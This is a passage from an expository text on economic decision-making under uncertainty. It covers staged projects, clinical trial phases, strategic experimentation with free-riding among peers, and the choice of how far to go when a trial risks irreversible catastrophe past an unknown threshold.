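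Brainard's case for caution has exceptions too. In Svensson and Williams's example about expectations, uncertainty makes the best policy more aggressive. *Learning About the Term Structure and Optimal Rules for Inflation Targeting* (2006) finds that active learning calls for stronger responses when the economy is fairly close to its target and weaker ones when it is far away.

Many economists object to experimenting with economic policy in order to learn. Cogley and colleagues quote Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said that you don't experiment on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". They also quote Robert Lucas, who thought that large social experiments "are best admired at a distance". Cogley and colleagues themselves caution that the gains they calculate are for the best possible experiment, and that many badly designed ones would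 do worse than not experimenting at all.

### Judging the size of a trial

Before starting a trial, a decider can work out what each hypothesis predicts at the planned size and compare the gap with the noise. For the pessimistic doctor, the predictions for an effect of 1 and no effect would differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation at a dose of 0.099. She would need about 400 readings at that dose, but only four at a dose of 1, for the gap to be twice the standard error of the average reading. A trial is also too small if good and bad results would lead to nearly the same next step, as they did after the cautious dose.

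Accurate forecasts can hide this problem. Wieland's passive learners learned to predict the results of the setting they used, but were still wrong about every other setting. In one of his simulated histories, a learner's beliefs barely moved for nearly 40 periods, although her results were far from the target throughout. If nobody has changed the setting for a long time, a good forecasting record is little evidence that the setting is right.

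A trial is too large when a smaller one would settle the next decision, or when ordinary variation will soon provide the same evidence. She should also compare each size with the next one up, because the first part of a trial may justify its loss even if the last part doesn't. In the ten-month example, raising the first dose from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.5 to the first month's loss and reduces later losses by only 0.73. This comparison assumes that losses rise smoothly with the size of the miss. If a dose of 1.5 could kill the patient, she would have to count that risk separately, and the largest dose worth trying would be smaller still.

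## Dividing a project into stages that each reveal something

A decider can also limit a risky step by dividing it into stages and deciding again after each one. Suppose a company is considering a new manufacturing process that has a 0.3 probability of working. A first stage costs 10 and reveals whether it will. Completion costs another 100, and a working process pays 200. If the company commits to everything at once, it expects 0.3 × 200 − 110, a loss of 50. If it pays for the first stage and stops after bad news, it expects

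−10 + 0.3 × (200 − 100) = 20

The difference of 70 is the expected saving from avoiding the completion cost of 100 seven times in ten. The process is no more likely to work than before, and the company will probably abandon it, but the first stage would still be worth up to 30.

### How poor a prospect is worth starting

Most projects reveal their value more gradually. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derive a rule for a sponsor who pays as she goes, collects the benefit only on completion and can stop at any time. Let μ be the benefit she now expects from the finished project, σ the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it, and C the expected cost of finishing. She should continue as long as

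C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least μ. It rises with μ, so the rule sets a lowest expected benefit at which she should go on. These are the values when finishing costs 100.

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit worth continuing for |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
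| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

Once σ exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, she should continue even if she expects the finished project to have negative value. She would finish only if its prospects improved, and otherwise would lose only what she had spent by the time she stopped. If μ, σ and C are all 100, she would break even on average if she had to finish the project, but being able to stop makes it worth 22.

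Only uncertainty that the stages will resolve counts towards σ. Roberts and Weitzman show that uncertainty no research can remove doesn't change the rule. So a company can't justify a pilot by citing an unpredictable market unless it will learn something about that market from the pilot.

The formula assumes that news arrives in small amounts and that σ falls in proportion to the remaining cost. One reason for the second assumption was that so little was known about how uncertainty shrinks in real projects. In the opening example the news arrives all at once, so the company should work backwards from the last decision instead of using the formula.

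Some stages are optional. If the company could skip the first stage and build the process for 100, it should pay for the test only when the probability of success is between 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1 it should give up, and above 0.9 it should build without testing. The test is worth most at 0.5, where building and giving up look equally good. Roberts and Weitzman find the same symmetry when research is gradual, as when a planner compares a coal-fired power station with a nuclear one.

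### Uncertainty that only spending resolves

A company may be surer of what a project will be worth than of what it will cost. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992; journal version 1993) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the job will take, and the company can resolve it only by doing the work. Input-cost uncertainty is about wages, prices and regulations, which change whether or not the company is building.

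Suppose a company is considering a project that pays 2.8 when finished. The first phase costs 1 and has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, the company needs a second phase costing 4. If it commits to finishing, its expected cost is 3, so it expects to lose 0.2. But if it plans to stop when it finds that it needs the second phase, it expects to gain 0.5 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.4.

Now suppose a project pays 3.2 and costs 3 today. Next year its cost will be either 2 or 4, with equal probability. Building today gains 0.2. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × (3.2 − 2), or 0.6, on average. Uncertainty about input costs is thus a reason to wait, since the company learns those costs by waiting, whereas technical uncertainty is a reason to start because the company resolves it by working on the project.

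With technical uncertainty alone and no discounting, Pindyck's model gives a simple limit. If V is the value of the finished project and s the standard deviation of its total cost, as a fraction of expected cost, the company should start when expected cost is below

V × [1 + s²/(1 + s²)]

At s = 0.5, a common figure for large projects, the limit is 20% above V. Input-cost uncertainty usually has a larger effect. In one of his calculations, where V is 10 and the interest rate is 5%, the limit is 8.9 if costs are certain. Technical uncertainty of a little under 50% raises it to 10.7, but input costs that fluctuate by 20% a year lower it to 4.9.

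Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, when a kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and utilities expected to pay $1,435 for it. Technical uncertainty alone raised the highest cost at which a plant was worth starting from $1,550 to between $1,609 and $1,881. Adding uncertainty about input costs, mainly from future regulation, lowered that limit to between about $870 and $1,290, so the average plant was no longer worth starting. Under the most uncertain regulation he considered, utilities would have done better to stop work on plants that were 40% complete. Several utilities did cancel unfinished plants, including one that was more than 90% complete. Canceling that plant is harder to justify on his average figures, because about $144 more per kilowatt would have finished capacity worth $2,000. Its owner would have needed reason to think that far more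 work remained.

### Which project to investigate first

A company with several candidate projects has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for projects that each reveal their payoff after a single outlay, when the company will use only the best one. It gives each project a reservation value z, which satisfies

cost = expected excess of the payoff over z

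This is the index of a closed box from the discussion of bandit problems. For a project that costs 10 to investigate and has a 0.3 chance of paying 100, the equation is 10 = 0.3 × (100 − z), so z is 66.7. The company should investigate this project only if the best payoff it has already found is below 66.7. It investigates projects in descending order of z and stops when the best payoff it has found exceeds the z of every remaining project.

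Payoffs below z do not affect the ranking, so the rule favours projects with a small chance of a large payoff, as it did with the two closed boxes. If two projects offer the same expected net gain and each either succeeds or pays nothing, the company should start with the one less likely to succeed.

In Weitzman's own example, the projects also take different lengths of time. Research on one technology costs 15, takes a year, and leads to savings of either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Research on another costs 20, takes two years, and has a one in five chance of leading to savings of 240, and otherwise saves nothing. At 10% interest, the first project is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. But their reservation values, adjusted for delay, are 56 and 58, so the company should start with the second project.

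Weitzman warns that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The projects must be independent, the company must study them one at a time, and it cannot abandon one halfway through. He therefore suggests using the ranking as a rough guide for planning.

### What each phase of a clinical trial reveals

Drug development is the best-documented example of staging. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the traditional sequence. In Phase I, researchers give rising doses to a few people, usually healthy volunteers, mainly to test safety. In Phase II, they give the drug to a small group of patients to look for an effect and a suitable dose. In Phase III, they test that dose in a larger group.

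*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, counting each drug intended for a particular disease as one programme. The last column of the table starts with 1,000 programmes and applies those rates in turn.

| Stage | Main question | Success rate | Programmes left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe enough to continue, and at what doses? | 47.3% | 473 |
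| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | Does it work in a larger group? | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | Is the evidence good enough for approval? | 91.8% | 67 |

If the three phases cost 1, 3 and 20, running all of them would cost 24 per drug. With these success rates, stopping after a failure reduces the average to about 5.

Each phase leaves some questions unanswered. Testing a drug on healthy volunteers can't show whether it cures a disease. A Phase II trial with 100 patients in each group would often miss an improvement in the cure rate from 50% to 60%, because the standard error of the difference is seven percentage points. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 has a 10% chance of appearing among 100 patients and a 95% chance among 3,000. Even a trial that treats 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one in 10,000.

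Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells the database behind these figures. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) caution in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that selection may bias samples from industry-curated databases. IQVIA's newer summary, *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (2026), describes industry-wide success rates as holding steady.

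A stage with a low success rate may still be working well. Chancellor reports that the Phase I rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. He attributes this to companies enrolling more patients in Phase I and looking for early signs that a drug works, so they can drop weak candidates before the expensive trials. But success rates in the later phases also fell, when better screening alone should have raised them. He suggests that companies may also have moved on to harder diseases after using up the easier opportunities.

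### Designing the stages

When the company can choose the order of its tests, it should divide each test's chance of ending the project by its cost and start with the highest result. Suppose a project must pass two independent tests. One costs 4 and has a 20% chance of ending the project, while the other costs 10 and has a 60% chance. Starting with the second costs 11.6 on average, against 12 for starting with the first. If the second test cost 20, the cheaper one should come first, even though it is less likely to find a problem. Roberts and Weitzman reach a similar conclusion for gradual research, where the stages that give the most information per unit of cost should come first. They mention wind-tunnel tests on small models, which can remove much of the uncertainty about a new aircraft for a small share of its total cost.

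Adding stages to a project also takes time. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the average interval between one trial and the next grew by three months in 2025. The savings from abandoning some projects at an extra stage have to make up for the delayed benefits of the rest.

The company should also fix its stopping rule before results arrive. In the opening example, completion is worthwhile only if the probability of success is above 0.5, so the company can list in advance the results that would leave the probability below that level. A rule made afterwards is easy to fit to the results. Even an honest researcher who checks the trial results for an ineffective drug five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as a standard test is significant at the 5% level, has a 14% chance of declaring that the drug works.

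Rules for stopping early can also spare patients a pointless trial. BioWorld (2025) reported that a panel recommended ending a trial of vilobelimab, a treatment for a rare ulcerating skin disease, after analysing the first 30 patients. The panel saw no adverse events, but recommended stopping for futility, meaning the trial was unlikely to show a benefit.

An early stage's result also has to predict the results of later ones. Suppose the company's first stage always passes processes that work but also passes a fraction f of those that don't. The expected gain of 20 becomes 20 − 70f, which falls to zero when f reaches about 29%.

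Animal research shows how weak the connection can be. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injury in small rodents and found that 20% led to human trials for the same or a related condition. Among 83 drug therapies with enough clinical data to classify, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the condition in question, and four more succeeded with caveats. We can't tell from these numbers how much the rodent studies helped, because we would need to know how often drugs that failed in rodents would have worked in people, and companies rarely develop those drugs further.

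Genetic evidence seems to be a more useful early indicator. *ct-validation*, which presents software for testing such indicators, cites an estimate that drugs are about 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval when human genetics supports the link between their target and the disease. The paper adds that the estimate is hard to reproduce because it relies on proprietary data.

### How staged projects go wrong

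A project can pass several stages without facing its main risk. The older form of Phase I came close to this, because more than three-quarters of programmes passed but it revealed little about whether the drug worked. A drug that didn't work was the most likely reason for a project to end in Phase II. In the opening example, if the first stage revealed nothing about whether the process would work, the company would lose 10 and be no better able to decide. Passing such a stage can do further harm if managers treat it as evidence of success.

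Staging also fails if the company ignores the stopping rule too often. If it continues after bad news a fraction q of the time, its expected gain is 20 − 70q, the same formula as for a test that passes bad projects. Even a perfect test therefore gains the company nothing if it overrides bad results about 29% of the time.

Companies often stop trials for reasons that have little to do with a rule about results. Researchers used software from the company Epistemic AI to classify why trials were terminated, and the company reports that business decisions were the most common reason in Phases II and III (Epistemic AI, 2026). Such a decision can be sensible, for instance if a rival has already taken the market. Because these decisions are so common, a terminated trial is weak evidence against the drug, and counts of terminations don't measure how often sponsors follow their own rules.

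Sunk-cost pressure is the temptation to continue because of what one has already spent. Evidence of it in drug trials is thin. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites a finding by Wong and colleagues that sponsors complete Phase III trials more often than Phase II trials, and suggests two possible reasons, commitment and selection. Selection alone could explain the difference, because only the more promising drugs reach Phase III. The cancelled nuclear plants show that companies will sometimes write off very large sums. Pindyck also cites work by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, who found that conflicts between investors and better-informed managers can cause too many projects to be abandoned.

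Decision-makers can guard against both mistakes by comparing only the remaining cost with the remaining benefit. Suppose the company has spent 100 on its process when it learns that finishing will cost another 60 and that the finished process will earn only 80. The project will lose 80 overall, so in hindsight the company should not have started it. But it should still finish, because stopping now would lose 100.

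## Allowing for others who are experimenting too

A company working through a staged project may discover that a rival is a few months ahead with the same idea. If the company can see the rival's results, it can learn from trials it doesn't pay for, so it has less to gain from its own next trial. The rival may be watching the company for the same reason.

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the bandit problem to several people who face the same uncertain option and can watch one another. The information from each trial is then a public good, which everyone can use without using it up, whether or not they helped produce it. Someone who makes a trial bears the whole loss but receives only part of the benefit, and this free-rider effect leads people to make fewer trials than would be best for the group. Bolton and Harris also describe an opposing encouragement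 effect. A person may keep trying an option longer than she would alone, because good results would bring the others back to it and she could then learn from their trials.

### Three people with the same option

Keller and colleagues show how strong free-riding can be. In the earlier example, the safe option pays 1 a year, and the risky one, if good, pays an average of 2 a year in lumps that arrive about once every five years. With a discount rate of 10%, a lone decider gives up on the risky option when her probability that it is good falls to 25%. Suppose three people face this choice. Their risky options are either all good or all bad, and each person sees what the others choose and receive.

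At 25%, someone trying the risky option loses 0.5 a year in expected payments, and the chance of a discovery is worth exactly 0.5 a year to her. It is worth another 0.5 a year to each of the other two, but she has no reason to count their gains. A team of N people trying to maximise their total payoff would count them. Their cutoff has the same formula as the lone decider's, with Nλ in place of λ:

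team's cutoff = rs / [rg + Nλ(g − s)]

which is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, for three people.

A lone decider who starts at 50% gives up after 5.5 years without a payment. Lowering the probability to a given level takes the same total trial time whoever does it. Going from 50% to 12.5% divides the odds by seven, which takes ln 7/0.2, or 9.7 years of one person's time. The longer trial reduces the chance of abandoning a good option from one in three to one in seven.

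People acting separately settle into an equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only her own. Keller and colleagues study plans that depend only on the current probability, and find one equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. In this example, all three people use the risky option full time until the probability falls to 46%, then begin to hold back, hoping to learn from the others. At 40% each spends 23% of her time on it, and at 30% only 1.5%. They stop altogether at 25%, as a lone decider would.

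Keller and Rady (2015) point out in *Breakdowns* that effort falls too quickly for the group to reach the cutoff in finite time, so it approaches 5.5 years of trial but never completes them. The three people take about 16 years to lower the probability to 30%, compared with 4.2 years for one person alone and 1.4 for the team. Despite learning more slowly, none of them is worse off than she would be alone, because she could always ignore the others.

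Taking turns works better because someone is always using the risky option full time until the probability reaches 25%. Keller and colleagues show that sharing the burden more equally speeds up learning and raises the group's total payoff. But with a finite number of turns, the group still stops at 25%, since whoever takes the last turn has no reason to go further than she would alone. With infinitely many, ever shorter turns, the group could approach 12.5%, though too slowly. Keller and Rady note that such equilibria don't arise as the limit of models in which people act at separate moments, so these equilibria offer little practical hope.

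### Why encouragement sometimes disappears

The encouragement effect occurs only if one person's trial makes others more likely to try the option later, and their later trials are useful to her. In Keller and colleagues' example, the later trials aren't useful to her, because a single payment proves that the option is good and the person who receives it has nothing left to learn from anyone else.

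The doctor's treatment is different because one cure is only weak evidence. Suppose two doctors have both stopped using it at a probability of 6%. If one tried it again and the patient recovered, the probability would rise to 20%, above the 17% at which a lone doctor would continue. The other might then resume as well, and the first would have two sets of results to learn from. This possibility gives each doctor a reason to continue at a somewhat lower probability than she would alone. Bolton and Harris's model has this feature, since payoffs fluctuate continually and no single result is conclusive. Even in that model, the free-rider effect is stronger than this incentive to continue.

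### When trials reveal harm

In the examples so far, people wait for a success and lose confidence while none comes. With many new technologies, they watch for a failure and grow more confident while none occurs. Keller and Rady's example is the lithium-ion battery, which is lighter than nickel–cadmium. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

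Suppose an established machine costs 1 a year to run. A new machine costs nothing if it is good, but a bad one breaks down about once every five years, at a cost of 10 each time. With a discount rate of 10%, a lone user will try the new machine if she thinks the chance that it is good is above 25%, and a team of three will try it above 12.5%. These are the same cutoffs as before, because a bad machine costs twice as much on average as the established one.

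People acting separately now behave quite differently. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, they start using the new machine when the probability that it is good is about 20%, which is below the lone user's cutoff. Above 42%, they do what the team would do. If they start at 50%, all three use the machine full time until one of them has a breakdown, and five years without one reduce the probability that it is bad to 5%. A lone user would still put it at 27% after the same five years. Encouragement returns because each month without a breakdown is weak good news, which makes the others more willing to join in and produce more evidence. Free-riding therefore matters mainly when people are doubtful at the outset, since they have less and less reason to hold back the longer they use the machine without a breakdown.

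Keller and Rady show that, between the two thresholds, people would refuse a small amount of free evidence about the machine, because they would lose more from the change in one another's behaviour than they would gain from making better choices themselves.

### Shared information and shared harm

In Keller and Rady's model, each user's breakdowns harm only herself, but a battery fire on an aircraft also endangers its passengers. An externality is an effect on other people's welfare that the person acting doesn't take into account. A risky trial can both benefit others and harm them. According to *Networks* (2016), people generally do too little of what benefits others and too much of what harms them.

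Suppose three companies own neighbouring plots above the same rock formation, but only one has a drilling rig. A test well has a 30% chance of finding oil, which would be worth 40 to each company, and all three will see the result. The company with the rig therefore expects a gain of 12 before costs, and its neighbours expect 24 between them. Drilling also damages a fishery whose owners have no say in the decision.

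| Cost of drilling | Expected damage to the fishery | Net gain to the company | Net gain to everyone | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 16 | Drills, as it should |
| 10 | 40 | 2 | −14 | Drills, but shouldn't |
| 15 | 10 | −3 | 11 | Doesn't drill, but should |
| 15 | 40 | −3 | −19 | Doesn't drill, and shouldn't |

The company's choice is reliably right only if the damage equals the 24 that its neighbours gain. If the damage is smaller, it may drill too little, and if larger, too much. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) combines both effects in one condition for a decision-maker whose search harms someone else. She explores when the discounted value of her options exceeds her cost, c, but exploring is worthwhile for society only when that value exceeds c + δ(E − S), where E is the harm to others, S is the information they gain and δ is the discount factor.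 The paper concludes that such decision-makers tend to explore too much, but that follows only when E exceeds S.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested Keller and colleagues' model on 100 people in Sydney. Subjects played six games in groups of two or three. Each person chose between a safe option and a risky one that had an even chance of being good, and could see their partners' choices and payoffs. Games ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average. In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for every member or bad for every member, so they could learn from one another. In the control groups, each person's risky option was independently good or bad, so a partner's results gave no useful information.

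| Average for each kind of group | Pairs, same quality | Pairs, control | Threes, same quality | Threes, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the risky option while its quality was unknown | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Use where the theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Use where the theory says everyone should try | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time before a first success with exactly one person trying | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
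| Final payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The difference in overall use of the risky option is weak evidence by itself, because people who share results grow pessimistic faster. The figures for the free-riding range are better evidence, because they come from comparing subjects who should have held similar beliefs. Subjects who could learn from partners tried the risky option much less but earned more, although for pairs the difference in earnings was only marginally significant. They also spent far more time with only one person in the group trying the risky option, as in the equilibria where people take turns.

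Participants held back from experimenting even at optimistic beliefs, where waiting for a partner made no sense. Experimentation dropped further in the free-riding range, and this additional drop was larger than in the control groups for pairs, which suggests a strategic motive, but not for groups of three. Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, but the model they tested predicts none, so their result doesn't count against Bolton and Harris.

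In an earlier experiment, Boyce, Bruner and McKee gave one of two players less to lose from trying, which made it obvious who should go first. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that the subjects didn't know the odds that the risky option was good, so their guesses about those odds, or a dislike of not knowing them, could explain their choices.

People may also experiment too little for reasons other than free-riding. In *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja found that people playing alone commonly gave up earlier than the theory predicts, and suggested risk aversion as a possible cause. Hoelzemann and Klein's control subjects often made the opposite mistake. In two of the games, they still used the risky option about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time after the point where they should have stopped, though only persistent subjects would have reached that point.

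### Evidence from technology adoption

Free-riding is harder to identify outside the laboratory. Dong points to research on physicians, who learn about a newly approved drug from their own prescriptions and from those of other physicians. Allied companies also learn from one another about demand for a new product. These cases show that people learn from one another, which free-riding requires. But a physician who waits for colleagues' results may simply be more doubtful about the drug, or have patients who do well on the old one.

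The quality of a person's existing option could also explain who goes first. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, show that if two players' safe options differ enough, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the better safe option experiments less. They suggest this explains why innovations often come from start-ups. This is plausible, but start-ups differ from established companies in many other ways, including the kinds of people who join them.

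### When people keep their results private

Keeping results private doesn't necessarily remove free-riding, because players can still learn from each other's choices. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study two players who can see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player who keeps using the risky option may have had a success or may just be experimenting. Her persistence makes the other player more hopeful and more willing to try the option, which gives her a reason to continue even without a success.

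In every equilibrium of their model, the players experiment at least as much as they would if results were public. If neither player randomises, the total is at least the socially best amount and can be up to twice as much. Players can overshoot in one of the simpler equilibria, where each experiments for as long as she would alone and only then reveals by her next choice whether she has succeeded. In the running example, each would experiment for about 5.5 years, or 11 in total, whereas a team of two would stop after a total of eight.

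In an earlier paper, also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack let the players send each other messages. When results are public, the group still stops experimenting at the same cutoff as a lone decider, even if a mediator coordinates the players. When results are private, simple messages can sometimes achieve the socially best outcome, provided the players start out optimistic and successes aren't too frequent.

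These results don't make secrecy a good policy in general. While a success stays hidden, other people may keep using a worse option or repeat trials that have already failed. If trials also harm outsiders, more experimentation can be a net loss.

### Remedies and their limits

When people pool their data, each result reaches more of them, but they may carry out fewer trials. If the three people in the running example knew nothing of one another's choices or results, they would carry out up to 16.5 years of trials between them, compared with at most 5.5 if they pooled their data. Each person's chance of abandoning a good option is one in three either way, so pooling saves a lot of effort without making anyone's final choice more reliable. However, with pooled data all three would abandon a good option together one time in three, compared with one time in 27 if they worked separately.

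A duty to publish has a similar effect, because it makes private results public. Each trial becomes more useful to everyone else, but people have another reason to let somebody else go first. A regulator who wants more evidence may therefore have to pay for trials as well as require publication.

One way to pay pioneers is to offer a prize for the first success. In the running example, a success is worth 10 to each of the other two people, so a prize of 20 would give a lone pioneer reason to continue down to the team's cutoff of 12.5%. The sponsor would need to know roughly how much the discovery is worth to everyone else. Prizes are better suited to finding benefits than to finding harm, because a prize for years without a breakdown would tempt users to hide breakdowns.

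A group could instead assign trials to particular members. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, studied two players with different technologies for exploring. They found that the players experiment the same total amount in every equilibrium of the kind Keller and colleagues consider, but may reach an answer faster in some than in others. Agreeing on whose turn it is can therefore save time, but to get more evidence the group needs a binding commitment or a payment that keeps someone experimenting after she would otherwise stop. The member with the worst safe option loses least by going first, though she will reasonably expect the others to compensate her.

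The three oil companies could agree to split the cost of one well. If the well costs 15, each would pay 5 and expect a gain of 12, so they would drill a well that the company with the rig would have refused to drill alone. The agreement corrects a mistake if the expected damage to the fishery is 10, but creates one if the expected damage is 40 and the companies don't have to pay for it.

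## When a trial could end in irreversible catastrophe

The oil companies can lose the price of a well, and the user of a new machine can pay for a breakdown and go back to the old one. Both can still act on what they learned. A catastrophe here means harm that nobody can repair and that ends the decider's chance to choose again. If a trial could end in catastrophe, the decider can't count what she would learn from that result as a benefit.

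### When catastrophe is the only signal

Suppose a company can run a new process this year, next year, or both. There is a 20% chance that the process is dangerous, and if it is, each year of use has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. A year of use that ends safely earns 1, while a catastrophe costs 12 and closes the company for good. Only a catastrophe would reveal that the process is dangerous.

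Running the process for one year has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 12, a loss of 0.3. Running it for both years gives 1.75 safe years on average and a 15% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of 0.05. Since both options have an expected loss, the company should not run the process.

Running the process for a year and then deciding whether to run it again would not help the company. It would have that decision to make only if the first year ended safely, so it could choose at the start between running the process once and running it twice. The same holds for longer plans. If catastrophe is the only bad signal, the decider will face a later choice only if no catastrophe has occurred. She can work out in advance what she would then believe at each date, so an adaptive plan does no better than a fixed one.

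A safe first year still lowers her probability that the process is dangerous from 20% to 11%, so the second year is less risky than the first. If a catastrophe cost 10 instead of 12, running the process for both years would gain 0.25, although a single year would lose 0.1. But the company would get the same 0.25 by committing to both years from the outset.

Learning becomes valuable again once the company can get a bad result and survive it. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, starting again from a loss of 12.

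| Evidence available after the first year | Best plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is the only sign of danger | Never run the process | 0 |
| A dangerous process that gets through the year gives a warning half the time | Run it, and stop after a warning | 0.225 |
| The company has ten plants, can equip only one in the first year, and a catastrophe destroys only the plant where it happens | Run it at one plant, and at all ten if the year is safe | 0.22 |

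The warning prevents a second year of use in the 5% of cases where the process is dangerous, has done no harm yet and has shown a symptom. A second year would lose an average of 5.5 in those cases, so the warning is worth 0.275. If one of ten plants runs the trial, the expected loss in the first year is 0.03, and the other nine can use whatever the trial reveals.

Near misses can warn of a catastrophe before it happens. If a dangerous process produces nine near misses for every catastrophe, the first event will be a near miss nine times in ten. A company that always stops after the first near miss therefore has a 10% chance of catastrophe, while one that carries on indefinitely is almost certain to have one. This works only if the near misses and the catastrophe have the same cause, so a chemical plant learns little about explosions by recording slips on its stairs.

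### An unknown threshold

Often the danger depends on how far somebody goes. Suppose catastrophe follows as soon as some level of activity passes a threshold, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the planner has safely reached level a, her risk in going on to level b is

(b − a) / (10 − a)

Going from 0 to 1 carries a 10% risk of crossing the threshold. After five safe units, the next one carries a 20% risk, because the threshold must now lie in the remaining five. Each safe step makes the next step of the same size more dangerous because the planner is always moving to a level that hasn't been tried. The company's safe year made a second year less dangerous because the company was repeating the same activity.

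Reaching level 6 risks 60% in total, however small the steps. In steps of one unit, the chance of getting there safely is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/10

and sixty steps of a tenth of a unit give the same product. Moving slowly postpones the catastrophe without making it less likely. Nor does the planner learn anything by lingering at a level she has already reached. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes the same feature for someone drawing down a reserve. While the reserve is above its historic minimum, she runs no risk of crossing the tipping point, and she learns nothing more about where it lies.

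Suppose level Q pays Q a year for ever and a catastrophe reduces that to nothing. A plan to go to Q and stay there is worth Q × (10 − Q)/10 a year on average, which is highest at 5. A planner who reconsiders after every small step also stops at 5, because beyond that point the expected loss from another step exceeds the gain. If she takes over at a safe level of 7, however, she should stay there, because going back would give up income for no extra safety. Two planners with identical beliefs and aims may therefore settle at different levels if they start from different places. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, trace the general form of this result to the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel, who published it in 1994.

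Small steps reduce the risk if warnings come before the threshold. Suppose a warning appears whenever the threshold is less than one unit away. The planner can then move up one unit at a time and stop at the first warning. She never crosses the threshold, and she gets to 4.5 on average, compared with the 2.5 a year she could expect without warnings. If she moves two units at a time, she can cross the threshold before seeing a warning, and her chance of catastrophe on the way to 6 is 30%.

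The decision-maker also needs time to respond. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) compares the lead time between a prediction and the crossing of a threshold with the time people take to decide and then act. If the level rises by half a unit a year, a margin of one unit gives at most two years. A government that needs one year to decide and another 18 months to stop will be too late, even with a perfect warning. False alarms lead people to take costly action against a crossing that would never have happened.

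Small steps can also help if someone notices that the system has crossed a threshold and undoes the crossing. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, studied systems in which a slow drift sets off runaway feedback. They found that such a system can recover if the drift reverses soon enough, and that the largest safe overshoot varies with the inverse square of the time spent beyond the threshold. For example, a system that can tolerate an overshoot of 0.1 units for four years can tolerate 0.4 units for two. Detecting a crossing quickly therefore matters a good deal more than taking smaller steps. But the limit depends on how the system behaves near its threshold, which a planner who has never been there may not know.

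### When the effect comes long after the crossing

So far, a safe step has proved that the threshold lies further on. But if the harm takes years to appear, a step that seems safe may already have crossed it. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back after the first crack and will suffer less if she is near the shore when the ice breaks. In their model, though, the planner can't observe the first crack, only the final break.

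They define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already set off a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred. After a single jump it is

legacy = Fe^(−αt) / (1 − F + Fe^(−αt))

where F is the probability that the jump crossed the threshold, t the time since, and 1/α the average delay. Suppose the planner jumps from 0 to 5 and the delay averages ten years. The legacy starts at 50%, and if nothing happens it falls to 27% after ten years and 12% after 20.

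If she had climbed steadily to level 5 over 50 years, the legacy when she got there would be 17%. The slow climb is no safer as a plan, since 40% of the planners who tried it would have suffered the catastrophe before reaching level 5. But someone who takes over at level 5 needs to know which path her predecessor followed, because the legacy affects what she should do next.

Whether a high legacy is a reason for restraint depends on how damage varies with the level. Liski and Salanié compare the level a planner would aim for if she knew a catastrophe was under way with the level at which she would stop exploring if she knew none was. When damage rises steeply with the level, the first level is lower, and a high legacy is a reason to slow down or retreat. When damage hardly depends on the level, the first level is higher, and a high legacy is a reason to carry on.

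The paper's simplest application, in which benefits and losses are proportional to the level, shows both cases. Each extra unit brings a one-time benefit of 1, and each unit of retreat gives up the same amount. A catastrophe causes a loss of v for each unit of the level when it strikes. With a discount rate of 5% and an average delay of ten years, the loss from a catastrophe that is certainly under way has a present value of two-thirds of v per unit.

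If v is 4.5, that is 3 per unit, so retreating is worthwhile when the legacy is above one-third. A planner who has just jumped to 5 should retreat, while one who climbed there over 50 years should stay. If no catastrophe occurs, the planner who retreated gradually becomes confident enough to return to 5. She should go no further, because a planner starting from scratch would have stopped at 2.5.

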